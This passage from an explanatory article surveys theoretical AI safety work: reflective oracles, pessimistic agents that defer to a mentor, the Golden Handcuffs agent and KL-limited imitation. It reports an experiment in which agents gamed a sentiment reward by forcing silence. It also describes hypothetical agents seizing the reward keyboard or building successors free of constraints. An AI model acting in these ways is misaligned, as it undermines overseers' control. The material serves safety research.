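which requires q to be exactly 7/15. After any number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, and so only finitely many forecasts. The chance that randomly drawn payoffs produce an exact tie at any of them is zero.

Unless the two sides tie in expected payoff, a rational player shows one side for certain. If both players did this and predicted each other well, one of them would see that it was about to lose and switch. So at least one player's forecast must be badly wrong. Foster and Young extend the argument to players who look ahead, and prove that in some games at least one player, with probability 1, never learns to predict the other. As *Belief Learning* notes, the result depends on players optimising exactly. It can fail if a player is willing to randomise between two almost equally good actions.

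### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Both results depend on what players do when two actions are exactly equal in value. The solution in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* works by controlling what happens at these ties.

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult about questions it may be unable to settle by itself. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle in 2015. A program gives it a query (T, x, p), which asks whether program T, given input x, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. T may consult the same oracle. The answer must satisfy

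- yes, if the probability is above p
- no, if the probability is below p
- yes or no, possibly at random, if the probability is exactly p

The oracle can give any answer when the probability equals the threshold in the query, and this freedom prevents a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so any answer is allowed. No other mixture works. For example, if the oracle answered yes 30 per cent of the time, the program would output 1 with probability 0.7, and the oracle would have to answer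 yes every time.

An agent can use the same device to choose its actions. Let V(a) and V(b) be the best values it can expect after taking action a or b. The agent builds a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(a) − V(b) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is above one half. If V(a) is 0.8 and V(b) is 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the answer is yes and the agent takes a. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and the agent then acts at random between two equally good options. By ordinary computation, the agent could approximate the two values ever more closely and never find out whether they were equal.

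The class that solves the problem contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can generate, including all computable environments. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that the Bayesian mixture over this class also belongs to the class. Their main corollary is that a program with the oracle can compute an optimal policy for any prior on the class, provided that a program can approximate the prior's weights from below. An environment that contains other Bayesian agents of the same kind therefore has positive weight in each agent's prior.

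The matcher avoids the contradiction because its optimal policy s now consults the oracle, whose answer at a tie is a coin toss. An opponent can still run s, but it gets a separate toss, which agrees with the matcher's only half the time.

Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the class because the class violates part of the richness condition. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* explains that the class includes randomising policies but no deterministic versions of them. Foster and Young's theorem does not apply because the class is countable, which rules out payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also influence the agents' beliefs enough to make two values exactly equal.

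### What the solution costs

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* shows that one of them is limit-computable. This means that a program can print a series of guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, although we can't tell how close they are at any point. At stage k, the program has provisional answers to the first k queries and checks them by running the programs in those queries for k steps. If it can't extend its earlier answers, it goes back and revises them. It revises each answer only finitely many times.

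Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's solution is limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm can make guesses that converge to the right answer, but the error of any given guess is unknown. AIXI is harder to compute, because optimal policies for the standard universal class are not even limit-computable. The difference hardly matters in practice, since an agent that must act today can't wait for the guesses to converge. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein describe their solution as purely theoretical.

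The 2016 paper also left a gap. Its convergence theorem was for players who don't know the game and who use Thompson sampling, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players know their payoffs and simply maximise expected reward. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, whose authors include Leike and Taylor, fills the gap. It constructs a policy ζ inside the class that gives every possible course of play at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any chosen policy π in the class gives it:

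ζ ≥ c·π, with some c > 0 for each π

A player who expects its opponents to act like ζ has a grain of truth about all of them, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to any computable repeated game. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future eventually show each side about half the time, although Bayesian decision theory doesn't require them to randomise.

The weakest assumption is that all players consult the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can break ties differently, so an agent built on one may have no true model of an opponent built on another, and its prior would again be misspecified. The authors find the assumption hard to justify for human players, but speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. Another approach is to drop the requirement for a complete model of the other players. *Fixed points in mortal population games* names infra-Bayesianism,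 whose agents can use partial models, as a possible way to do this.

### Agents that model themselves

Self-reference can put the truth outside an agent's prior even when no other agent is present. An agent that predicts its own future actions, perhaps to save the work of planning them, needs its own policy among its hypotheses. Earlier work on one such agent, Self-AIXI, assumed this condition without giving a class that met it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* shows that the reflective class meets it.

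*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, bases a general theory on self-prediction. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each containing both the agent and its surroundings. An agent can then use what it learns about itself as evidence about others. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the agent expects the copy to choose as it does, so it compares a payoff of 0.75 for cooperating with 0.25 for defecting, and cooperates. An agent that took the copy's choice as fixed would defect.

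Meulemans and colleagues prove that, given a grain of truth, such agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how strongly its choices correlate with those of others. The grain of truth again comes from reflective oracles and a class that contains all computable universes, so the theory is incomputable because the oracles are.

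### A fatal first move

All these solutions put the truth into the prior, but they don't determine how much weight it gets or show what an untried action would do. The small class from the prisoner's dilemma shows how much this leaves open. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the partner plays π∞, which would cooperate forever. The agent gives this policy a weight of 5 per cent and nearly all the rest to π₁, which cooperates once and then defects.

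Defecting at once gives the agent a reward of 1, followed by 0.25 per round, which is worth

0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.25 = 0.325

The agent values every plan that begins by cooperating at no more than about 0.303, so it defects. The partner responds by defecting forever. The agent could have had a value of 0.75, but no later action can recover it. By the definition used here, the agent fell into a trap on its first move, even though its prior had a grain of truth of one in twenty.

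The agent's later experience seems to confirm its judgement. After it defects, π₁ and π∞ both predict that the partner will defect forever, so every forecast is correct and the weights do not change. Permanent defection by both players is also a Nash equilibrium, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem holds in full, but the agent never finds out that its partner would have gone on cooperating.

Players who don't know the game can do worse still. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* gives both players of matching pennies dogmatic priors of the kind described earlier, so each expects zero reward forever if it departs from a set pattern. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other player always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the other player wins one third, and both come to forecast these rewards accurately. Either could win every round if it alone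 changed its pattern, but neither tries because its prior makes the change look too risky.

Thompson sampling overcomes such dogmas because it sometimes acts on a hypothesis that the agent considers unlikely. If all players use it over the reflective class, the probability that each is playing within ε of its best reply approaches 1 in any computable game, even if they start out unaware of each other. But best replies, like asymptotic optimality, are defined relative to the current history, so an agent can fall into a trap and still meet both criteria. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a Thompson sampler would draw π₁ in the first round about 95 per cent of the time. It would then defect and permanently lose its partner's cooperation, after which defecting would be its best reply.

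## How does a pessimistic agent with a mentor guard against unknown dangers?

A Bayesian agent takes a fatal action if the models that predict the disaster have too little weight, and an agent that must explore everything eventually takes it regardless of the weights. Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that avoids both problems. It plans for the worst of the models it still finds credible, and it leaves most experiments to a mentor, who may be a person or a program already known to be safe. Designers can't define every bad outcome in a complex world and program the agent to avoid them all, so the agent has to avoid dangers they never described.

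### Planning for the worst credible model

The agent begins like any other Bayesian, with a model class M, a prior and a posterior. At each step it ranks the models by posterior weight and collects them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share β, which lies between 0 and 1. These models form its top set. The agent then looks for the policy π with the highest worst-case value,

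max over π of [ min over ν in the top set of V(π, ν | h) ]

Cohen and Hutter call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic". They adapted the rule from an optimistic agent that plans for the best model in a set, which encourages it to explore. Planning for the worst model discourages exploration.

Suppose the road around the lake is worth 0.90 in every model, while the ice is worth 0.95 if it is thick and 0 if there is a spring. The courier assigns 99 per cent probability to the thick-ice model and 1 per cent to the spring model. The ice is then worth about 0.94 on average, so a Bayesian courier crosses it. A pessimistic courier with β = 0.95 also crosses, because its top set contains only the thick-ice model. With β = 0.995, the top set also includes the spring model, so the worst case on the ice is 0 and the courier takes the road.

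In the trap bandit, whether a weight was negligible depended on the size of the loss. For the pessimistic agent, it depends only on β. A model in the top set counts in full, even if its weight is tiny and the loss it predicts is modest. The agent ignores the models outside the top set, whose combined weight is below 1 − β, even if they predict its destruction.

### When the mentor takes over

An agent that always planned for the worst would learn little about actions it had never taken. It therefore has a second model class, P, which contains policies that the mentor might be following. The agent keeps a posterior over these too, and updates it only on the steps where the mentor acts. To decide whether to hand over, the agent

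1. draws one world model and one mentor model at random from the two posteriors,
2. computes X, the value of following that mentor model in that world,
3. computes Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy, and
4. draws a positive random number Z, and defers to the mentor if X > Y + Z or if Y = 0.

Z must have some chance of being arbitrarily close to 0 and some chance of exceeding 1. A uniform draw between 0 and 2 is one suitable choice. With that choice, if the drawn mentor's value is 0.3 higher than the agent's own worst-case value, the agent defers with a probability of 15 per cent. For the cautious courier with β = 0.995 and a mentor who is known to drive across the ice, a typical draw gives X = 0.95 and Y = 0.90, so the courier defers to the mentor about one time in forty.

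The condition Y = 0 covers situations in which, for every plan, some model in the top set predicts a reward of 0 forever. The agent then always defers to the mentor.

### As good as the mentor, eventually

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment μ belongs to M, that the mentor's policy belongs to P, and that every reward the agent actually receives is at least some fixed positive amount. The agent must still consider a reward of 0 possible, although it never receives one. Cohen and Hutter do not assume that the agent can undo its mistakes, that the environment resets, or that the mentor is any good.

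Under these assumptions, they prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually exceeds the mentor's or comes within any given margin of it, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor goes to 0.

The proof begins with the merging of opinions. Every model either comes to match μ's predictions of what the agent will experience under its actual behaviour, or loses all its weight. After some time, the top set therefore contains only models whose predictions have come to match μ's, and the worst-case value among them is close to the true value. The assumption about rewards matters here because it keeps the true value above zero. The worst-case value then eventually stays above zero too, and situations with Y = 0 stop occurring.

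Suppose the mentor's policy kept beating the agent's by some fixed margin. The weights on the true environment and the true mentor policy both stay above some positive constant, so the agent would keep drawing this pair and deferring with at least some fixed probability. The mentor would then repeatedly act for k steps in a row, for any k, and the models in the top set would come to predict such stretches correctly. If those k steps earned more reward, the worst-case planner would take them itself. Any remaining advantage would have to come more than k steps ahead, where discounting reduces it to at most γᵏ, which is less than 0.007 for γ = 0.99 and k = 500. Since k can be arbitrarily large, no fixed margin can persist.

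These results hold in the limit and give no rate. The agent might never stop deferring to the mentor, even if its probability of deferring goes to zero. An agent that deferred with probability 1/t at step t, for example, would keep asking forever. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but traps make regret bounds impossible in fully general environments. Their standard, like asymptotic optimality, also does not count what the agent has already lost by falling into a trap, so safety must be proved separately.

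### A copy of the truth that ends in disaster

The safety theorem is about unprecedented events. An event E is any set of histories that end with an action, and E happens when the agent's history, including the action just chosen, belongs to the set. "The van drives onto the lake" is an event. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "the next action will probably send an email to the White House". Because the history stops at the action, a disaster that unfolds slowly has to be described as a property of the action that sets it off, such as "this action will probably kill everyone". A program may need much more computation to recognise that property than to recognise the deaths themselves.

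This theorem needs a model class with some structure, so Cohen and Hutter let M contain every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, such as polynomial time. A program must also be able to recognise E within related limits, tight enough that checking for E at every step does not take a model outside the class. Nobody has to write this program or know what it looks for. For example, if a spring lies under one spot on the lake, some short program can detect driving over that spot, so the theorem applies to that event even though neither the courier nor the designer knows where the spot is.

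The proof uses a model μ_E that copies the true environment exactly until E happens and pays 0 for ever afterwards. A program for μ_E consists of the program for μ and a check for E, so it stays within the limits, belongs to M and has positive prior weight. Write c_E for the ratio w(μ_E)/w(μ). Until E happens, μ and μ_E give the same probability to everything the agent observes, so Bayes' rule cannot change this ratio, and

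w(μ_E | h) = c_E · w(μ | h)

If this weight is above 1 − β, all the other models together weigh less than β, so the agent's top set must include μ_E. Any policy whose next action causes E has a value of 0 in μ_E, and therefore a worst-case value of 0. If some other policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent chooses that one. If none does, Y is 0 and the agent defers. The agent does not cause E by its own choice in either case.

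It can do so only if w(μ | h) at some point falls to (1 − β)/c_E or lower. The martingale bound limits the chance of this to (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)), which gives the theorem:

P( the agent never causes an unprecedented E itself ) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

With at least this probability, either the mentor takes the action that first brings E about, or E never happens. The bound approaches 1 as β approaches 1. The result holds for the agent's whole life and does not depend on the assumptions about the mentor or the rewards.

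The proof gives slightly more than the theorem states. The agent can fail on any of these events only through the same unlikely occurrence, a collapse in the weight of μ. The bound for one event therefore also bounds the chance that the agent causes any event whose c_E is at least as large.

The model μ_E is usually false, so the agent avoids E because of a punishment that may not exist. The hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior worked in the same way, but it needed nearly all the weight to control a Bayesian agent, whereas μ_E needs only slightly more than 1 − β to control a pessimistic one. The pessimistic agent can also rule out μ_E without taking the risk itself, if the mentor brings E about and the rewards continue.

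Two corollaries follow. First, let E be the event that the agent takes an action the mentor would never take in that situation. The mentor never causes E, and the agent probably never causes it first, so with β close enough to 1, E probably never happens. This requires that a program can tell, within the limits, which actions the mentor would never take. Second, while μ_E is in the top set, everything after E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent has no reason to work towards E as a means to something else.

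### How close to 1 must β be?

With weights like the universal prior's, c_E is about 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of bits that the check for E and the switch to zero reward add to the program for μ. Cohen and colleagues use the same estimate when they add a similar switch to models of a human's behaviour. Suppose that n is 10 and that the true environment has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Then c_E·w(μ) is 2⁻³⁰, and to keep the chance of failure below 1 per cent the designer needs

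1 − β ≈ 0.01 · 2⁻³⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹²

The agent needs a β so close to 1 mostly because μ has a low weight, which experience can raise. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose every action for a while and then using the resulting posterior as the agent's prior. If this raises the weight of μ to one half, a 1 − β of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ is enough.

Mentor-led experience cannot always raise the true model's relative weight. In the lake example, the spring adds 20 bits to the program. If the ice gives no sign of the spring and the mentor never drives over it, the true model keeps about a millionth of the weight of a rival without the spring. The bound then understates the agent's safety. Another version of the rival predicts disaster when the van drives over that spot, and if this version is in the top set, it keeps the agent away as well as the true model would.

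The length of E's description matters more. Ten bits is little more than one character of ordinary text, and few catastrophes can be described that briefly. An event that takes 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, to describe would require a 1 − β of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰⁴, even if μ had a prior weight of one half. The theorem doesn't require a designer to define the bad outcome, but computing the right β requires knowing c_E and w(μ), so the designer would have to guess how complex the dangers and the world are.

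Cohen and Hutter also describe a danger that much less pessimism might guard against. Suppose an operator types in the agent's rewards at a keyboard. In one of the agent's models, the reward depends on how satisfied the operator is. In another, it depends on which keys somebody presses. The two models have made the same predictions so far, but under the second, the agent's best plan is to seize the keyboard and defend it against everyone. A Bayesian agent might find it worthwhile to test which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its top set values the seizure no more highly than it would under the first model alone, which is presumably little, since the operator would not be satisfied. A sensible agent might give the first model substantial weight anyway, so β does not need to be extremely close to 1. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument and say that such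 reassurance deserves more rigour.

### The mentor who flips a coin

Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the agent does not become an imitator of its mentor as β approaches 1. The only actions are heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so the mentor's average reward is 0.75. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for every β, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half by a definite margin.

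The reason is that the agent must eventually do about as well as the mentor from every point on, including the points where it is about to choose tails. If heads never took the lead after such a point, the best possible sequence would alternate tails, heads, tails, heads, with a value of

1/2 + (1/2) · γ/(1 + γ)

This is 0.737 when γ is 0.9, which is less than 0.75, so heads must take the lead within a limited number of steps. The same reasoning applies at the next tails.

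Cohen and Hutter regard this as mostly good, because the agent learns that heads gives more reward and improves on its mentor. But they also use the example to show a drawback. Suppose an observer starts with even odds between a fair coin and one slightly biased towards heads, and call E the event that the observer becomes 99 per cent certain of the bias. If the mentor made every flip, the probability of E would be at most about 1 per cent. But if the suspected bias is small enough, the agent's surplus of heads makes E certain to happen eventually, whatever β is.

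This is consistent with the safety theorem, which says that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause E. The mentor must therefore be the one who causes it. The agent can build up a surplus of heads until one more would convince the observer, and then avoid that last one. But if it stayed below the threshold forever, its reward would fall too far below the mentor's, so it keeps handing control to the mentor from time to time. Eventually it does so when a single head is enough, and the mentor's fair coin lands heads.

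The mentor has then caused an event that would have been very unlikely if the mentor had acted alone. The coin is harmless, but the same could happen with an accident. A surgeon who almost never loses a patient might lose many if an assistant kept operating up to the most dangerous point and then called the surgeon in. The theorem therefore rules out a disaster only if the mentor would avoid it in every situation in which the agent might hand over, not just probably avoid it when working alone. Ebtekar and Cohen raise the same concern about their own agent, whose mentors inherit the consequences of other policies' actions.

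### When the mentor is wrong

The theorem places no limit on what the mentor does. If the tenant's mentor has never heard of carbon monoxide either, the mentor will light the gas heater on the night the flue is blocked, without violating the guarantee. A mentor's mistake also sets a precedent. If the mentor once drives over a weak spot and the ice happens to hold, the model that predicted disaster is refuted. "Driving over the spot twice" is still a new event, but it takes a longer program to describe, so the protection against it is weaker.

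The mentor's task is easier in one respect than that of a supervisor who watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions. Cohen and Hutter note that a supervisor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to a critical failure. The mentor only has to avoid carrying it out, and a person acting normally is unlikely to carry out a long and peculiar sequence by accident. This helps against failures that only a clever planner would find, but much less against a hazard like the blocked flue, which a person could encounter through ordinary behaviour.

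### Harmless novelties

The definition of E does not refer to harm, so the agent treats good and bad surprises alike. If the town builds a bridge across the lake, a sufficiently pessimistic courier will not use it until the mentor has. This is a minor restriction, since the mentor only needs to cross once. The restriction is more serious when the mentor can't set the precedent, for example when an outcome needs more skill than any person has. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent cannot reach such outcomes, and the same argument applies to Cohen and Hutter's agent.

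Some new events, such as "the millionth step has come", have short descriptions and happen whatever anyone does. If the corresponding disaster model is in the top set, all plans have a worst-case value of 0 and the agent calls the mentor. For any fixed β this happens only finitely often, because the agent runs out of events simple enough to trigger it, but running out may take a very long time. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in any environment, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions however much data their developers collect. The theorem that deferrals die away therefore gives no useful estimate of when a real agent could manage without its mentor.

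For the same reason, it is uncertain whether a safe agent of this kind would be worth having. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that it would be useful. They ask how often people fail to notice and exploit patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, given what those people have seen, and answer, with some hesitation, that this happens very often. An agent that is 99 per cent pessimistic should be able to exploit those patterns and so outperform a human mentor. But in the worked example above, the agent had to be at least 99.9995 per cent pessimistic, even with an implausibly simple disaster and a true model that already had half the weight. Patterns that meet this standard are rarer, and people may have noticed a larger share of them.

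According to the informal post that introduced Cohen and Hutter's agent, a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and it is unclear how useful the agent would be once β is high enough to inspire confidence. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, doubted that a method with no information about human values can be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other techniques. An agent that always deferred would be safe but pointless. The performance theorem rules out that outcome in the limit for every β below 1, but the agent could still defer for longer than anyone is willing to wait.

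### No practical algorithm

The post also calls the agent "definitely not tractable". To find the top set, a program has to compute posterior weights for one model after another until it has ruled out every model further down the list. Cohen and Hutter give a procedure for this and a planner that comes within ε of the best worst-case value. The planner goes through every possible future up to the step at which discounting makes the remaining rewards worth less than ε. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is 459 steps ahead. With only two actions and two possible rewards, there are more than 10²⁷⁶ such futures.

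The planner also differs slightly from the definition of the agent. It picks the worst model anew at each step of a plan, whereas the definition uses a single worst model for the whole plan. Allowing the model to change partway through makes the worst case at least as bad, so the program may be more cautious than the agent it approximates. This does not weaken the safety argument, because using μ_E at every step is still one of the cases considered, but it may reduce performance.

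A practical version might train an adversary to take the agent's plan and search for a simple model that fits all past observations and predicts the plan will turn out badly. The protection would depend on the search finding such a model whenever one exists. If the search misses it, the agent goes ahead as though that model had no weight. The post gives this as one of the main reasons for doubt, because a heuristic that makes the agent fast enough to run may also invalidate its guarantees.

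*Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023), a doctoral thesis, restates the safety result and concludes that the agent needs more efficient ways to measure its own uncertainty. It contributes a faster version of Gaussian process regression, a standard way to predict an unknown function with error bars. The usual computation time grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. With the new method, the time grows only slightly faster than the amount of data. This makes it faster to estimate uncertainty within one family of smooth functions, but the theorem needs a model class that contains the true environment and, for every event that matters, a copy of that environment in which the event leads to disaster.

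## Can the same protection be had by a simpler agent or by an imitator?

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent must search for the worst credible model for every plan. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, Golden Handcuffs, skips that search and maximises ordinary expected reward. It is cautious because its models allow rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designer chooses, even though the designer knows that the real rewards lie between 0 and 1.

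### An agent with little to gain and much to lose

Suppose the agent earns 0.9 at every step by familiar means, and a new scheme could raise this to 1 at best. The agent has little to gain, so if L is a million, the scheme is worth trying only if the agent puts the chance of receiving −L forever below about one in ten million.

The Golden Handcuffs agent's universal prior includes, for any event that a program can recognise and that has not yet happened, environments that match all past experience but give a reward of −L forever once the event occurs. Cohen and Hutter's safety proof used the same kind of environment, but with a reward of 0 after the event. Their agent counts such a model in full as soon as it enters the top set. The Golden Handcuffs agent instead averages over models by weight, so a model with a weight of one in a million matters only if its penalty is around a million.

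Before each action, the agent computes the highest expected value it could obtain. If this is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action instead. No real reward is negative, so only imagined penalties can push the value that low.

The agent also hands control to mentors at random, because it would otherwise never learn how much reward a mentor's policy earns. At step t it starts a mentor rollout with probability t^(−1/3), picking one of its mentors at random to act for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. Rollouts slowly get longer, so the discounted rewards after they end matter less and less. With γ = 0.99, a rollout near step one million lasts about 230 steps, and the next one starts after about 100 of the agent's own steps, so mentors act about 70 per cent of the time. Their share falls to about a quarter near step one billion and 4 per cent near step one trillion.

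Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, with this schedule, the agent comes to do about as well as its best mentor. The agent's shortfall at each step is the amount by which the best mentor's value exceeds its own. The expected sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps grows about as T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. The sum of the shortfalls can therefore grow no faster than about T^(5/6), so the average shortfall per step goes to zero.

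Ebtekar and Cohen call this sublinear regret, but they compare the agent with its mentors from each history the agent has reached. Like asymptotic optimality, this measure doesn't count what the agent has already lost. Protection against traps must therefore come from the rule that hands over control at −1.

### Stopping complexity

Ebtekar and Cohen use a measure of novelty to work out when that rule applies. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the agent's history entry by entry and halts at that moment. "Stop when the van first drives onto the lake" is a short instruction, so that moment has a low stopping complexity. An ordinary delivery in the third year has no distinguishing feature, so the program may have to count the steps up to it, which requires storing a long number.

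A program made of random bits has some probability of halting at a given moment, and that probability is high when the moment's stopping complexity is low. Along any one history, these probabilities add up to at most 1. So at most a thousand moments can have a probability of one in a thousand or higher, and in this sense novelty is always rare.

Every program that halts at some moment can be turned into an environment that pays −L from then on. Let m be the probability that a random program halts at the present moment. The agent then gives a probability of at least m/c to receiving −L forever, where the constant c allows for the extra code. Its expected value is at most

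1 − (L + 1) · m/c

which is −1 or lower once m reaches 2c/(L + 1). If L is a million, a two-in-a-million chance of permanent disaster is enough to call the mentor.

The same calculation limits what the agent can do by its own choice. It acts only when some action has an expected value above −1, and it takes the best one, so it never picks an action that creates such a novel moment. Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that the agent is never the first to trigger an event E if

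L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises E and C is a constant. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this one leaves no probability of failure. It also helps after the event. If a simple catastrophe does occur for the first time, the agent immediately yields to a mentor, who can take precautions or shut it down.

One precedent may not be enough to free the agent. It can trigger E for the nth time only if

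n · log²(n + 1) > L · 2^(−K(E) − C)

If L is a thousand times the minimum for E, the event must have happened at least 36 times before the agent can cause it. A courier of this kind would not cross the new bridge until its mentors had crossed it at least 36 times, however safe each crossing was.

### The price of a large L

A larger L covers more complicated events but makes the agent ask for help more often. Whenever its expected value is −1 or lower, it gives a probability of about 1/L or more to negative rewards in the near future. These never come, so each false alarm moves a little weight towards models that did not predict them. The true environment starts with weight w(μ), which limits how long this can go on. The expected number of steps on which the agent defers for safety is at most

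L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ))

With L = 10⁶, γ = 0.99 and w(μ) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the theorem allows about 7 × 10⁹ deferrals, which would take about 220 years at one step per second. The actual number could be much lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

An L of a million also gives little protection. It is slightly less than 2²⁰, so the safety condition covers only events for which K(E) + C is below 20 bits, and C alone might be that large. Covering an event that takes 1,000 bits to describe requires an L of at least 10³⁰¹, and the limit on deferrals grows in proportion to L. Cohen and Hutter's agent needed a similarly extreme β for an event of that length, so averaging simplifies the agent's rule, but the same protection still requires an extreme parameter.

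The performance bound weakens even more, because it grows with the square of L. For the same L, γ and w(μ), and a single mentor, it becomes informative only after about 2 × 10⁴³ steps. Before that, the agent could do as badly as possible at every step without violating the bound.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no program can compute their agent or even decide in every case whether its expected value has reached −1. They suggest that neural networks might approximate it, but they report no experiments. The agent also blocks good novelties, not only bad ones.

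They also worry that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then took over the original agent might be unable to stop the new one. If the mentors never built such a successor, building one would be an unprecedented event, so a large enough L would prevent it. But a program that recognises every way of building one could be very long.

### Why a Bayesian imitator is a weak anchor

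Developers of language models usually limit novelty in a different way, by keeping the trained model close to a reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models with rewards learned from human judgements, describes the usual method. As of 2026, most implementations subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to KL(π‖b), the KL divergence of the model's policy π from the reference policy b, measured in nats. If the reference policy drives onto the ice one time in a thousand, an agent that always does so adds ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, to the divergence with its first crossing.

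In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues explain why this can fail when the reference policy is a Bayesian imitation of a trusted mentor. If the mentor would never drive onto the ice, a policy that does so is infinitely far from the mentor but only 6.9 nats from an imitator that can't rule the action out. Training makes the imitator give high probability to what the mentor does, but it can leave some probability on actions the mentor would never take.

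The problem is worst in novel situations. For every model of the mentor, a universal class contains a copy that predicts the same behaviour until some event E first happens, and reward-maximising behaviour from then on. Evidence from before E cannot distinguish the two. Similar copies made Cohen and Hutter's agent cautious because they predicted disaster, but in an imitator they predict that the mentor might maximise reward, which allows the imitator to do so too.

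After E, the agent can follow a near-optimal policy at a total cost of at most

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(u)

bits, each worth about 0.7 nats. Here d is a constant for the planning code, K(U) is the length of a program for the agent's utility function, and u is a number that tells the planner how much reward to aim for. The cost doesn't depend on how long the agent goes on acting or how much data the imitator learned from. An agent with a fixed budget can imitate the mentor for as long as necessary, wait for a sufficiently simple new event, and spend the budget then. More data uses up some simple events, but others keep arriving.

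Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent with a limit on this distance raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its reward, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of the mentor. A limit of 1 per cent would let the agent raise the probability of a high-reward catastrophe by up to one percentage point. With a finite KL limit, anything impossible under the reference policy at least stays impossible.

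### The silent teacher

To see whether real models behave this way, Cohen and colleagues trained agents on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the original Mixtral played the student. A separate program scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1 as the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

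The original Mixtral was also the reference policy. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because it either stopped the agent from learning or became negligible beside the reward, so the researchers built a limit for the whole conversation into the agent's network. Three agents had a limit of 20 nats and four had a limit of 10, but the researchers discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

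The agents learned to send empty replies. When the teacher said nothing, so did the student, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. The agents with 20 nats used much of their budget on the first few empty replies, after which staying silent used very little. They also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. The agents with 10 nats could not force the student into silence, but they used nearly all their budget trying and had moderate success.

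With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can consistently behave in a way that the reference policy would only about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 of the conversations people collect for training. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved further than that from the people whose writing Mixtral had learned to predict.

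Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the budget left silence about as frequent with 10 nats and made it more frequent with 20. A low average divergence per token is therefore little reassurance in a long conversation, because the switch can add to the divergence only once and still benefit the agent until the end.

GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the original model's teaching above that of the 20-nat agents in 88.7 per cent of pairs, and above that of the 10-nat agents in 84.7 per cent. It rated the 10-nat agents' teaching above that of the 20-nat agents in 82.3 per cent.

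The experiment is good evidence that an agent can easily steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show. It is weaker evidence for the theorem about novel events, because no unprecedented event had to happen first. Language models also tend to continue any pattern already in the transcript, which may be enough to explain why silence became so easy. Cohen and colleagues note that maximising reward is not what makes silence simple, so that step of their argument remains untested. They also could not test their proposed repair, because no one knows how to compute it for a model of this size.

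### An imitator that may decline to act

The repair is to replace the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that ranks its models of the mentor by posterior weight. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the mentor to act.

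Suppose the top set contains two equally weighted models of a courier's mentor:

| Action | First model | Second model | Bayesian imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
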